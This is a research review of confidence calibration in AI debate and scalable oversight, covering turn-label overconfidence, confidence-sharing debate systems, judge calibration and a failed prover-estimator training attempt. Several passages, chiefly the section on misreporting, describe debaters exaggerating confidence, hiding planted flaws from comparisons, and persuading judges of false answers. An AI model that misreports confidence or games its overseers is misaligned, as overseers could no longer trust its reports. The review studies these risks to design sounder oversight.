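A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether these labels affect a model's confidence in an answer. They used post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). They gave each model the same question and answer twice, once with the answer in the model's own turn and once in the user's message.

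They then measured confidence by reading the token probability of "true", asking for a percentage, or asking the model to choose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared in the model's own turn. The first four rows are averages over the six models.

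| Test | Token probability | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, without answer options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, multiple choice, GPT-5.2 only | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The abstract's "up to 26%" higher confidence is a difference in percentage points and corresponds to the average for phrases on multiple-choice MMLU. The gap varied widely between models. With phrases, it was 46 points for the larger Qwen3 model but under 3 for the larger Llama model.

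On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers placed each of the four options in the model's turn as if it were the model's answer, so three-quarters of these answers were wrong and many were ones the model would never have chosen. This placement alone raised the model's confidence. Its confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but depending on the method, it added up to between 198% and 315% when the options were in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's message.

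Some of the effect may come from wording. For percentages and phrases, the prompt asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Wording may also have affected the results of Michael and colleagues, who told models that a ready-made answer was their own before asking how likely it was to be right.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' remedy is to present the model's answer as user input before asking for its confidence. On multiple-choice MMLU, this reduced the average calibration error from 0.288 to 0.190 for token probabilities, from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for phrases. But when models are overconfident and 75% of the answers are wrong, almost any downward shift will improve calibration. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it doesn't establish that the remedy helps models tell right answers from wrong ones. For token probabilities, the error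 was still about twice that of the pretrained versions (0.096).

The bias is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. However, the user's message in these tests presented an answer without arguing for it. A persuasive opponent might raise a model's confidence in other ways.

These results come from question answering, but they matter for Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proposal to compare the two debaters' token probabilities at each step of an argument. Suppose both debaters run the same model, and Bob's copy gives a step a probability of 0.70 when it reads the step as user input. If Alice's copy reads the same step in its own turn, a bias of 16 points would raise its estimate to 0.86. An experimenter could mistake this gap, which comes only from how the step is labelled, for evidence that Alice knows something Bob has missed.

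The bias could also hide a real difference. Alice's copy might notice a weakness in the step that Bob misses. Without the label, the copy would give the step 0.70 and Bob would give it 0.86, but the label could raise the copy's estimate to match Bob's. Showing both models the argument in a new conversation, as user input with the same wording, would be safer. This would remove the difference in labels, but also anything Alice knew from her earlier reasoning, unless the experimenter included that reasoning in both prompts.

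### Confidence shared between cooperating agents

In multi-agent debate, where models work towards a joint answer, confidence scores can help them decide whose answer to adopt. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, first looked at ordinary multi-agent debate on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. When only one of two models started with the right answer, fewer than half of the debates ended in agreement on it.

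Lin and Hooi's system, ConfMAD, attaches a confidence score to every message. GPT-4o mini debated either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4 for an opening round and two more, and the system chose the answer with the highest confidence. The score was either the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities or a number the model stated. Lin and Hooi tested both kinds of score with and without Platt scaling, which they fitted on separate questions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the two benchmarks above and two sets of math problems.

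| Method | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No shared confidence | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 72.5% | 76.4% |
| Token probabilities, Platt scaling | 73.5% | 78.6% |
| Stated confidence, uncorrected | 73.3% | 77.0% |
| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 74.5% | 78.2% |
| One model must oppose the other | 67.8% | 69.2% |

Sharing uncorrected scores added about two points, and calibration added another one or two. Neither source was clearly better. Part of the gain may come from how the system settled disagreements, since ConfMAD took the more confident answer, while the version without scores chose at random. But the models' own final answers also improved. For example, Llama's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 69.3% to about 75%.

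The scores were useful because the model with the right answer tended to report higher confidence. When Phi-4 corrected GPT-4o mini on MMLU, Phi-4's confidence in the opening round averaged 81.0 and GPT-4o mini's averaged 71.6. When GPT-4o mini corrected Phi-4, GPT-4o mini averaged 72.5 and Phi-4 averaged 68.0.

The last row of the table shows an earlier system in which one model has to oppose the other's answer and a moderator decides. Lin and Hooi observed that the opposing model gave wrong answers even to questions it could have answered correctly. Its role required it to disagree, so its answer was poor evidence of the answer it would otherwise have given.

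Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, give a theoretical reason for sharing calibrated confidence. If identical agents all update in the same way, debate doesn't change the expected share of right answers. Suppose two of five agents are right, and each of the five then copies an agent chosen at random. On average, two will still be right. If the right agents report confidence of 0.8, the wrong ones report 0.5 and all five copy in proportion to confidence, the expected number rises to about 2.6. Zhu and colleagues also start the debate with a more varied set of answers, which makes the right one more likely to be among them. Debate with both changes consistently did better than ordinary multi-agent debate and majority voting on six question-answering benchmarks.

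*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) reports less benefit from ConfMAD. The study tested 30 pairs drawn from 14 open-weight models, with prompts that asked for collaboration. The five tasks were yes-or-no questions, two tests of recognising an author's stance, hate-speech detection and college-level MMLU. One round of ordinary debate had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) 3 to 8 points below that of the better single model on four tasks and 4.4 points above it on MMLU. ConfMAD scored within one point of ordinary debate on every task.

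Elahi and colleagues also wanted a single probability for the pair's final answer. In their main method, each agent keeps its first answer unless the exchange has raised its confidence by more than a learned threshold. The system then combines the two confidence scores $c_1$ and $c_2$. If the agents agree, and their scores count as independent evidence, the result is

$$c = \frac{c_1 c_2}{c_1 c_2 + (1-c_1)(1-c_2)}$$

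Adding the log-odds of two agents that each have a confidence of 0.8 gives a combined confidence of 0.94. But agents that have read each other's reasoning don't provide independent evidence, so Elahi and colleagues multiplied the combined log-odds by a discount fitted on separate questions. The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings. Its median was 0.65, which would reduce the combined confidence in this example from 0.94 to 0.86. Discounting lowered the calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 when the scores came from token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the models stated them.

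Token probabilities and stated confidence again performed about equally well. With a final temperature correction, the combined method had an average Brier score of 0.206 using token probabilities and 0.202 using stated confidence, compared with 0.218 and 0.214 for a single model. Elahi and colleagues had calibrated all the scores on labelled questions before combining them, so these results don't show that the uncalibrated scores were equally good.

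### When a debater gains by misreporting

These cooperative systems rely on honest scores, and none of their agents earns a reward for having its own answer chosen. A debater trained to win would earn one, so in ConfMAD, where the highest score decides the answer, it would do best to report 100 every time. If both debaters did this, the system would have to choose between them at random.

The same problem affects the method of combining scores. Suppose one agent is honestly 0.8 confident and its opponent, whose honest confidence in a different answer is 0.6, reports 0.99. For disagreements, Elahi and colleagues' formula without the discount chooses the answer with the higher score and gives it a probability of

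$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.2}{0.99 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.01} \approx 0.96$$

With honest scores, the system would have chosen the other answer, with a probability of about 0.73. A discount of 0.65 would make it less certain but wouldn't change its choice. In the example of five agents who copy one another, if the three wrong ones reported 0.95 instead of 0.5, the expected number of right answers would fall to 1.8, below the two they started with.

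A correction fitted to a debater's honest scores on past questions will be wrong once the debater starts to exaggerate. The experimenter can refit it, but if the debater now reports 100 for every claim and is right 70% of the time, the best correction turns every score into a probability of 0.70. That probability is calibrated but can't separate the debater's true claims from its false ones.

Prover-estimator debate avoids this problem because Alice never rates her own claims and the rewards penalise Bob for misreporting. The proposed comparison of the two models' token probabilities lacks this protection. Suppose Alice has planted a flaw in a step, and the step's probability is 0.02 according to her model's answer token and 0.9 according to Bob. The comparison would expose the flaw, but if the experimenters then used it to correct Bob's estimate, Alice would lose the 0.88 she could have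 expected to gain by saying his estimate was too high.

If Alice is trained under those conditions, she gets more reward when her answer token agrees with Bob's, even while she still uses her knowledge of the flaw to choose where the debate goes. Her token probabilities would then be least reliable on the steps where the experimenters most need them. The experimenters could reduce this pressure by using the comparison only to measure the debate, not to train either debater.

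## Judges' probabilities after reading a debate

A debater trained to win can gain by misreporting its confidence, but a judge has no side to defend. The judge can give a probability for each answer instead of just naming a winner. These probabilities are usually for the final answer, so they can't replace Bob's estimates for subclaims, but they show how well a reader stays calibrated when someone is trying to persuade them.

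### From a verdict to a probability

Human judges can simply divide 100% between the two answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had judges do this before the first speech and again after every round, and let the debaters see the numbers. The judge decided when to stop and then received the score

$$S_{\text{judge}} = \log_2 p^* - 0.05\,t$$

Here $p^*$ is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The first term is a logarithmic scoring rule with the sign reversed, so higher is better. A judge who is 70% sure scores −0.51 if right and −1.74 if wrong. At 99%, the scores are −0.01 and −6.64. The second term gives the judge a reason to stop when another round is unlikely to help.

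An experimenter can get a probability from a model judge by asking for one, sampling several verdicts, or reading the probabilities of the tokens that name the winner. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that GPT-4-Turbo gave overconfident and poorly calibrated probabilities when asked directly. They then used people's judgments of earlier debates to fine-tune it to write its confidence as text. The best calibrated estimates still came from the token probabilities of the debaters' names, which fine-tuning had made less extreme.

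### The judge's probability as a reward

If debaters get a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a speech that raises the judge's probability for their answer from 55% to 95% earns nothing extra. Using the judge's probability as the reward gives them credit for that increase. This reward can be computed without knowing the correct answer, so debaters learn to raise the probability whether or not their answer is true.

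Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in this way by having it debate copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches for one side, and the system played both out to the end of the debate and averaged the judge's final probabilities. If the averages were $r_1$ and $r_2$, the target probability for preferring the first speech was

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If the first speech leads to an average probability of 0.70 and the second to 0.50, the target is 0.80, a clear preference. If an overconfident judge gives 0.99 and 0.97 instead, the target is 0.53, and training hardly distinguishes the speeches. If a judge jumps from 0 to 1 over a trivial difference, the target is 0.999, and training strongly favors one of two nearly equal speeches.

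The researchers also tried the logarithm and the log-odds of the judge's probability as rewards. With the logarithm, raising that probability from 1% to 2% gives the same reward as raising it from 50% to 100%. Debaters trained on the logarithm won 79% of debates against the model before this training, and those trained on log-odds won 76%. But they won only 41% and 42%, respectively, against debaters trained on the probability itself. These win rates show which reward produces better debaters, but don't establish which leads to more truthful verdicts.

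### Human judges

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to debate and judge questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. They also ran both procedures with GPT-4 as the expert.

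| Setting | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1, better than the average in every setting except human debate. The length penalty explains only part of these low scores. Without the penalty, the average for human debate is about −0.76, while a judge who was right 84% of the time and always reported 84% would have scored −0.63. The judges' own probabilities therefore scored worse than a constant 84% would have.

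The reason is that judges were overconfident when nearly certain. A judge with 84% accuracy would average −0.76 by reporting 95% every time. In human debates, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. When their confidence was below 90%, judges tended to be underconfident after human debates and overconfident after human consultancies.

Small samples limit what the calibration errors in the table can show. If confidence were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an average error of about 0.08 over 87 sessions and 0.06 over 154. Human debate's larger sample could therefore explain some of its advantage. GPT-4 debate had the lowest error when the researchers counted the probabilities from every round, but apparently only because many of these were between 50% and 60%.

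Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured the calibration of 21 human judges with the Brier score. The judges' accuracy and Brier scores varied less in debate than in consultancy, so an overseer using consultancy would depend more on picking a good judge. Most of the variation in consultancy came from sessions in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Judges were slightly more confident after debates.

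### Model judges with and without an opponent

Arnesen and colleagues tested their fine-tuned judge on 433 questions of the same kind. It was right 68% of the time after a consultancy and 77% after a debate. They also tried two setups in which the judge heard both sides but the consultants could not respond to each other.

One method averaged the judge's probabilities from two separate consultancies, one for each answer. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 after hearing only A's consultant, and gives B 0.7 after hearing only B's. The second number implies 0.3 for A, so the average is 0.6. Averaging cancels a constant tendency to believe whoever is speaking, and it raised accuracy to 72%. Showing the judge both consultants' speeches together raised accuracy to 75%, which is only two points from the accuracy of debate. Debates with one round of speeches also worked as well as those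 with two, so rebuttals seem to have contributed little.

Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four points, although the judge had not been trained on their debates. The study compares the judge's calibration before and after fine-tuning, but for the trained debaters it reports only accuracy and win rates. It is therefore unclear whether the judge stayed calibrated as the debaters learned to move its probability.

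*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader comparison, across nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy. Most judges were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone if the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't read. On text questions with no hidden article, debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate than it was alone, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

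These results are also accuracies and win rates, and don't include calibration. They show that judges often favoured an answer based on whether it came first or second, and did so more in debate than in the other procedures. This bias is a source of error in probabilities read from a judge.

### Weak judges on code and logic puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests more recent models on tasks with nothing hidden from the judge. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic running the same model decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue for their positions, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Because the critic may agree with the proposer, this setup is less adversarial than the debates described so far.

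The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 problems from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model infers a rule from examples and produces the right grid. The main baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution with no critic. In the shorter versions of these procedures, the judge saw only the solution for consultancy, or the solution and the critic's opening position for debate.

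The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising wrong ones. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points the judge's rate of accepting solutions rose or fell once it saw the critic's opening position.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
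|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +0.140 | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 63%, 13% | +0.140 | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | 61%, 29% | +0.157 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +0.014 | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.002 | +3.4 | −0.6 |

A judge can raise its macro-F1 merely by giving more balanced verdicts. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 by accepting half of them but only about 0.40 by accepting 90%. The last two columns don't have this problem, because random guessing would change both equally. In the first three rows the two changes differ by 25 to 37 points, so the critic helped those judges tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Opus 4.5 gained mainly by accepting correct solutions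 it had rejected when it saw them alone.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge. To measure checking, the researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. The judges in the first three rows did so in 78% to 100% of cases. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% to 82% of cases. With one, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise tended to summarise the critic's claims. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two conditions, because it had only five pairings and the conditions held or failed together in each.

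The size of the gain also depended on the baseline. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen judge, macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while macro-F1 after debate stayed at about 0.83 to 0.84, so debate's advantage shrank from 0.140 to 0.033. With the original judge and a simpler prompt, the advantage was 0.073. Rebuttals again made no measurable difference.

The study's reported measures use true-or-false verdicts, so they don't measure calibration. In the three successful pairings, the judges' macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A judge that mostly follows its critic therefore shouldn't be much more confident than the critic's record justifies.

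### Reading confidence from a judge's activations

When a judge writes out its reasoning, the token probability of its verdict is usually close to 0 or 1, and repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested a linear probe, a small model that uses the judge's internal activations to predict whether its verdict is correct. They took the activations at the last token of the judge's response and fitted a linear regression to minimise the Brier score on verdicts whose correctness they knew. The judge needed no further training.

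The judges compared pairs of responses, with no debate. Radharapu and colleagues trained the probes on two datasets: one of correct and incorrect responses to questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and one of human preferences between chat responses. They tested the probes on two benchmarks not used in training, JudgeBench and RewardBench.

Their main metric, the Kuiper statistic, avoids the bins that make calibration error unstable. One sorts the $n$ verdicts by confidence $S_j$, sets $R_j$ to 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and keeps a running total:

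$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (R_j - S_j)\,S_j \qquad\qquad \text{Kuiper} = \max_k C_k - \min_k C_k$$

The total starts at $C_0 = 0$ and moves away from zero when confidence is consistently too high or too low. Multiplying by $S_j$ gives more weight to confident verdicts. A judge that reports 90% every time and is right 70% of the time has a Kuiper statistic of about 0.18 and a calibration error of 0.20.

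The table shows calibration error for two of the eight judges, for comparison with the other results. "Samples" is the share of ten sampled verdicts that agree with the majority.

| Test | Llama 70B: stated | Llama 70B: samples | Llama 70B: probe | Qwen 32B: stated | Qwen 32B: samples | Qwen 32B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
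| Human preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench (unfamiliar) | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench (unfamiliar) | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe was best in five of the eight comparisons and used about a tenth of the computation of drawing ten samples. By the Kuiper statistic, it ranked the same in every row. For gpt-oss-20B on the correctness set, the probe had a better Kuiper statistic than repeated sampling (0.069 against 0.093) but a worse calibration error (0.119 against 0.098).

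On RewardBench the probe was worse than both alternatives for both judges. Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to the probe's caution. The judges are right more often on this benchmark, so the high confidence they usually state is closer to their accuracy. Caution is safer when a false alarm does less harm than a missed error, but if debaters are rewarded with the judge's probability, it would distort that reward.

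The probe also requires access to the judge's activations, which commercial interfaces generally don't provide, and thousands of verdicts with known answers. The study didn't train debaters to persuade the judge. Debaters rewarded for the probe's output might find wording that changes the activations without improving the argument.

### What a persuasive false argument does to the probability

The clearest evidence that consultants can shift a judge's probability comes from Arnesen and colleagues, who trained consultants to raise the probability the judge gave their answer. Before training, the judge gave the consultant's answer more than 50% in 36% of sessions, and afterwards in about half. Consultants argued for the wrong answer as often as for the right one, and the judge became no more accurate, so its rate of agreement must have risen by about 14 percentage points for both false and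 true answers.

In this case the shift partly corrected an earlier error. The judge had at first doubted consultants too much, since their assigned answers were right half the time. The untrained GPT-4-Turbo had the opposite bias, agreeing with the consultant 72% of the time.

The consultants also seem to have learned the weaknesses of one judge. When the researchers replaced that judge with an untrained GPT-4o, the consultants' win rates with the two judges correlated at only 0.51, compared with 0.98 for debaters. Debaters face an opponent who can reply, which makes it harder to win with tricks that work on just one judge. Training also nearly doubled the amount of text debaters quoted from the story.

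Skilled people can be as misleading as trained models. In the experiments by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. With the length penalty removed, judges working with human consultants scored on average about what a judge with 74% accuracy would get by reporting 92% confidence every time, which suggests that many of the deceived judges were quite sure. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who were right in 87% of sessions when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because catching it in a clumsy lie made the right answer clear.

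Judges are misled less often when the arguing model has an opponent. Kenton and colleagues studied cases where the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. Without an opponent, judges were equally convinced by right and wrong answers. With one, they rejected wrong answers far more often, but they also rejected somewhat more right ones. These results cover only the judges' verdicts, not their probabilities.

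Judges in most of these experiments had no prior opinion, because the stories were fictional. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instead recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19, and collected 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy. Compared with consultancy, debate led to more accurate judgments, fewer harmful changes of mind, and confidence that better matched correctness. The benefits were largest for people with mainstream views. Among sceptics, debate reduced overconfidence.

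### Final answers and subclaims

All of these studies scored the judge on a final answer or on a choice between two responses, and none reports how well calibrated the judge was on individual claims in a debate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues came closest by collecting probabilities after each round, but those probabilities all concern the same final answer.

Accuracy on final answers is also weak evidence of how well a judge would do in prover-estimator debate, where the judge rules only on the last claim. A judge who answers 84% of questions about whole stories correctly could be right about nearly all of these smaller claims, or could still make mistakes that a prover learns to predict.

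Even a modest error rate would matter, because the final verdict has the largest weight. Suppose the four functions that the program change depends on are all correct, and Bob gives each a probability of 1. If the judge wrongly rejects a correct function one time in ten, Alice can call Bob's number too high and gain 0.1 on average, which is more than the 0.0625 that an honest Alice gets from an honest Bob. Bob can protect himself by lowering his number to 0.9, the chance that the judge will accept the function, so training would teach him to predict the judge's mistakes as well as the truth. To stay consistent, he must then give the whole change a probability of at most 0.9, although it certainly works.

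## Training an estimator on debate subclaims

Guan and Hou tried to train language models for both roles in prover-estimator debate, but neither model learned its role. They published the results in the proceedings of an AAAI symposium in June 2026.

### An attempt with small Llama models

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was correct. The prover split this claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each one a probability, and the prover chose which one to pursue. At the last level, larger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) checked the final claim several times, and the majority verdict served as the ground truth.

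Both debaters started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. At every iteration, Guan and Hou updated the estimator to lower its Brier score on labelled subclaims. At every fifth iteration, they also updated the prover with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares the rewards of several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. A penalty kept the prover close to the original model. They repeated the experiment with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 iterations took four days and 200 GB of GPU memory.

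Some of the highest spikes in the estimator's Brier score disappeared early in training, but the score never fell steadily. The estimator's accuracy, averaged over five iterations, stayed near 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs hardly differed from the original model's. Guan and Hou concluded that a prover with frozen weights would probably have behaved similarly. With the two larger models, the Brier score still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero.

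In a sample transcript from the 3B model, the first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though its prompt included the passage. This can't have been its usual behaviour, because an estimator that always stayed near 0.5 would have had an almost constant Brier score of about 0.25. The heavy fluctuation in the score suggests that it often gave much higher or lower probabilities.

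When neither model was learning, a few debates received a perfect Brier score of zero because the estimator had failed to write a valid probability. This made the baseline look better than it was.

Small samples could explain much of the fluctuation. In the baseline, each score is an average over three debates. Suppose each debate supplies two subclaims, and a perfectly calibrated estimator assigns each a probability of 0.7. Its expected score is 0.21, but the average over six subclaims has a standard deviation of about 0.07. That is larger than its expected advantage of 0.04 over an estimator that always says 0.5. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 would take about 340 independent subclaims. If the training curves use similarly small samples, noise could hide a real improvement.

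The accuracy of 0.6 is also hard to interpret, because Guan and Hou don't report what share of the subclaims was true. If 60% were true, an estimator could reach this accuracy by calling every subclaim true. They report neither accuracy on the final answers nor results for the two baselines they describe, a model that answers directly and a debate without probabilities.

### Incentives, scale or labels

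Guan and Hou call the failure structural and not an artifact of scale. They think the protocol rewards honesty once both debaters play well, but gradient-based training doesn't teach the models to play well. The general concern is reasonable. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that learning should be central to work on scalable oversight, because a debate that can certify an answer doesn't by itself provide a way to train a model to find it.

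However, the experiment is weak evidence for this explanation. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and a lack of direct supervision for the subclaims among the limitations, and describe the rewards as noisy and only weakly correlated with correctness. Any of these could have prevented learning even if the incentives were sound.

The prover also had little opportunity to learn. It got one update every five iterations, which is at most 20 in 100 iterations or 24 in the longest 8B run, and the penalty discouraged large changes. A prover that hardly changed can't have converged to a new strategy, although according to the abstract, the agents converged to degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapsed into uninformative ones.

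Noisy labels could have pushed the estimator towards 0.5 on their own. If the source of truth gives the wrong label with probability $e$, whatever the claim, the estimate with the best expected Brier score for a claim with probability $p$ of being true is

$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.95$, the best estimate is 0.77 if the label error rate is 20% and 0.59 if it is 40%. An estimator that learned perfectly from such labels would seem unsure of claims it could judge well.

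The way labels reach the higher claims may be a worse problem. Guan and Hou write that the verdict on the last claim "induces correctness labels for the path of subclaims", although elsewhere they refer to a truth value for each subclaim. If they passed the last verdict up to the claims above it, many labels would be wrong. Suppose the claim is "the pilot lied to protect her brother", and the prover splits it into "the pilot lied", which is true, and "her brother was in danger", which is false. If the debate follows the first subclaim, the parent is wrongly labelled "true". In an obfuscated argument with one false subclaim in ten, this would mislabel the parent nine times out of ten if the prover chooses which subclaim to follow at random.

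Guan and Hou also don't explain how they used the Brier score to train the estimator. They call this step supervised training and distinguish it from reinforcement learning. But the invalid outputs show that the estimator output its probabilities as text, and the gradient of a Brier loss can't pass directly through sampled text.

### Departures from the protocol

The experiment also differs from the protocol the theorems cover. Guan and Hou worked from the 2025 preprint, so some differences from the July 2026 text by Brown-Cohen and colleagues were unavoidable.

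| Part of the debate | July 2026 protocol | Guan and Hou |
|---|---|---|
| Main answer | Alice chooses it | For example, a base model proposes it or the system samples one of the options |
| Bob's estimates | A joint distribution over all the subclaims | One probability per subclaim in the training loss |
| Alice's bets | She calls each estimate too low, too high or about right | The paper describes no such call |
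| Alice's reward | Gains from her bets, weighted by stability, plus the opening reward | Credit for exposing poor estimates and for subclaims that lead to correct answers |
| Bob's reward | The exact opposite of Alice's | Brier score against labels |
| Last claim | A human judges it, using evidence that Alice produces without seeing the debate | Larger models check it repeatedly and take a majority vote |
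| Updates | Several for Bob for each one for Alice | Five for Bob for each one for Alice |

Only the update schedule matches closely. The difference in the first row matters most for the conclusion that debate failed to elicit the truth. In the theorems, Alice is rewarded for choosing the right answer, but she can't choose it if the system assigns her a wrong one to defend.

Guan and Hou also describe the estimator as a trusted agent. In the theory, Bob is an opponent who would report false probabilities if doing so increased his reward, and the consistency rewards give him a training signal at every level without human labels. The experiment replaces these rewards with a Brier score against labels, so it doesn't test whether they are a strong enough signal to train an estimator.

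The rewards in the two versions can't be the same either. Under the published rules, a prover that accepts every estimate always ends with zero or slightly more, because it makes no bets and the opening reward is never negative. If the prover's average stayed below zero, either it had not learned this strategy or the implemented game didn't offer it.

Guan and Hou introduced repeated checks of the last claim to reflect the stability requirement, as redundant evidence did in the 2025 preprint. But several checks by one model tend to share its mistakes, and they don't make the steps above the last claim less fragile.

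### Rewarding calibration outside debate

Experiments in question answering suggest that a model of similar size can learn calibrated confidence when the labels are good. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason, answer a question, analyse its own uncertainty and write a confidence $q$. With $y = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

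$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model therefore gets the highest expected score by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting $q = p$, which scores $p^2$. The correctness term is needed because the Brier penalty alone would give an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right an expected score of −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0. With both terms, the honest answer's expected score is 0.36 and the deliberately wrong answer still scores 0.

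A logarithmic penalty doesn't work with the same correctness term because the penalty has no upper limit. The honest 60% answer would score about −0.07 on average, so the model would score higher by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives another way to understand the reward. Suppose a system uses the model's answer only if the stated confidence is at least some threshold $t$, and scores $y - t$ when it does. Adding up this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

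$$\int_0^q (y - t)\,dt = qy - \frac{q^2}{2}$$

This is half of $R$. Training on $R$ therefore weights every threshold equally, whether the user wants an answer at 30% confidence or only at 95%.

Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. The last three columns are averages over six other question sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

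| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other sets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, probability of answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correctness, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
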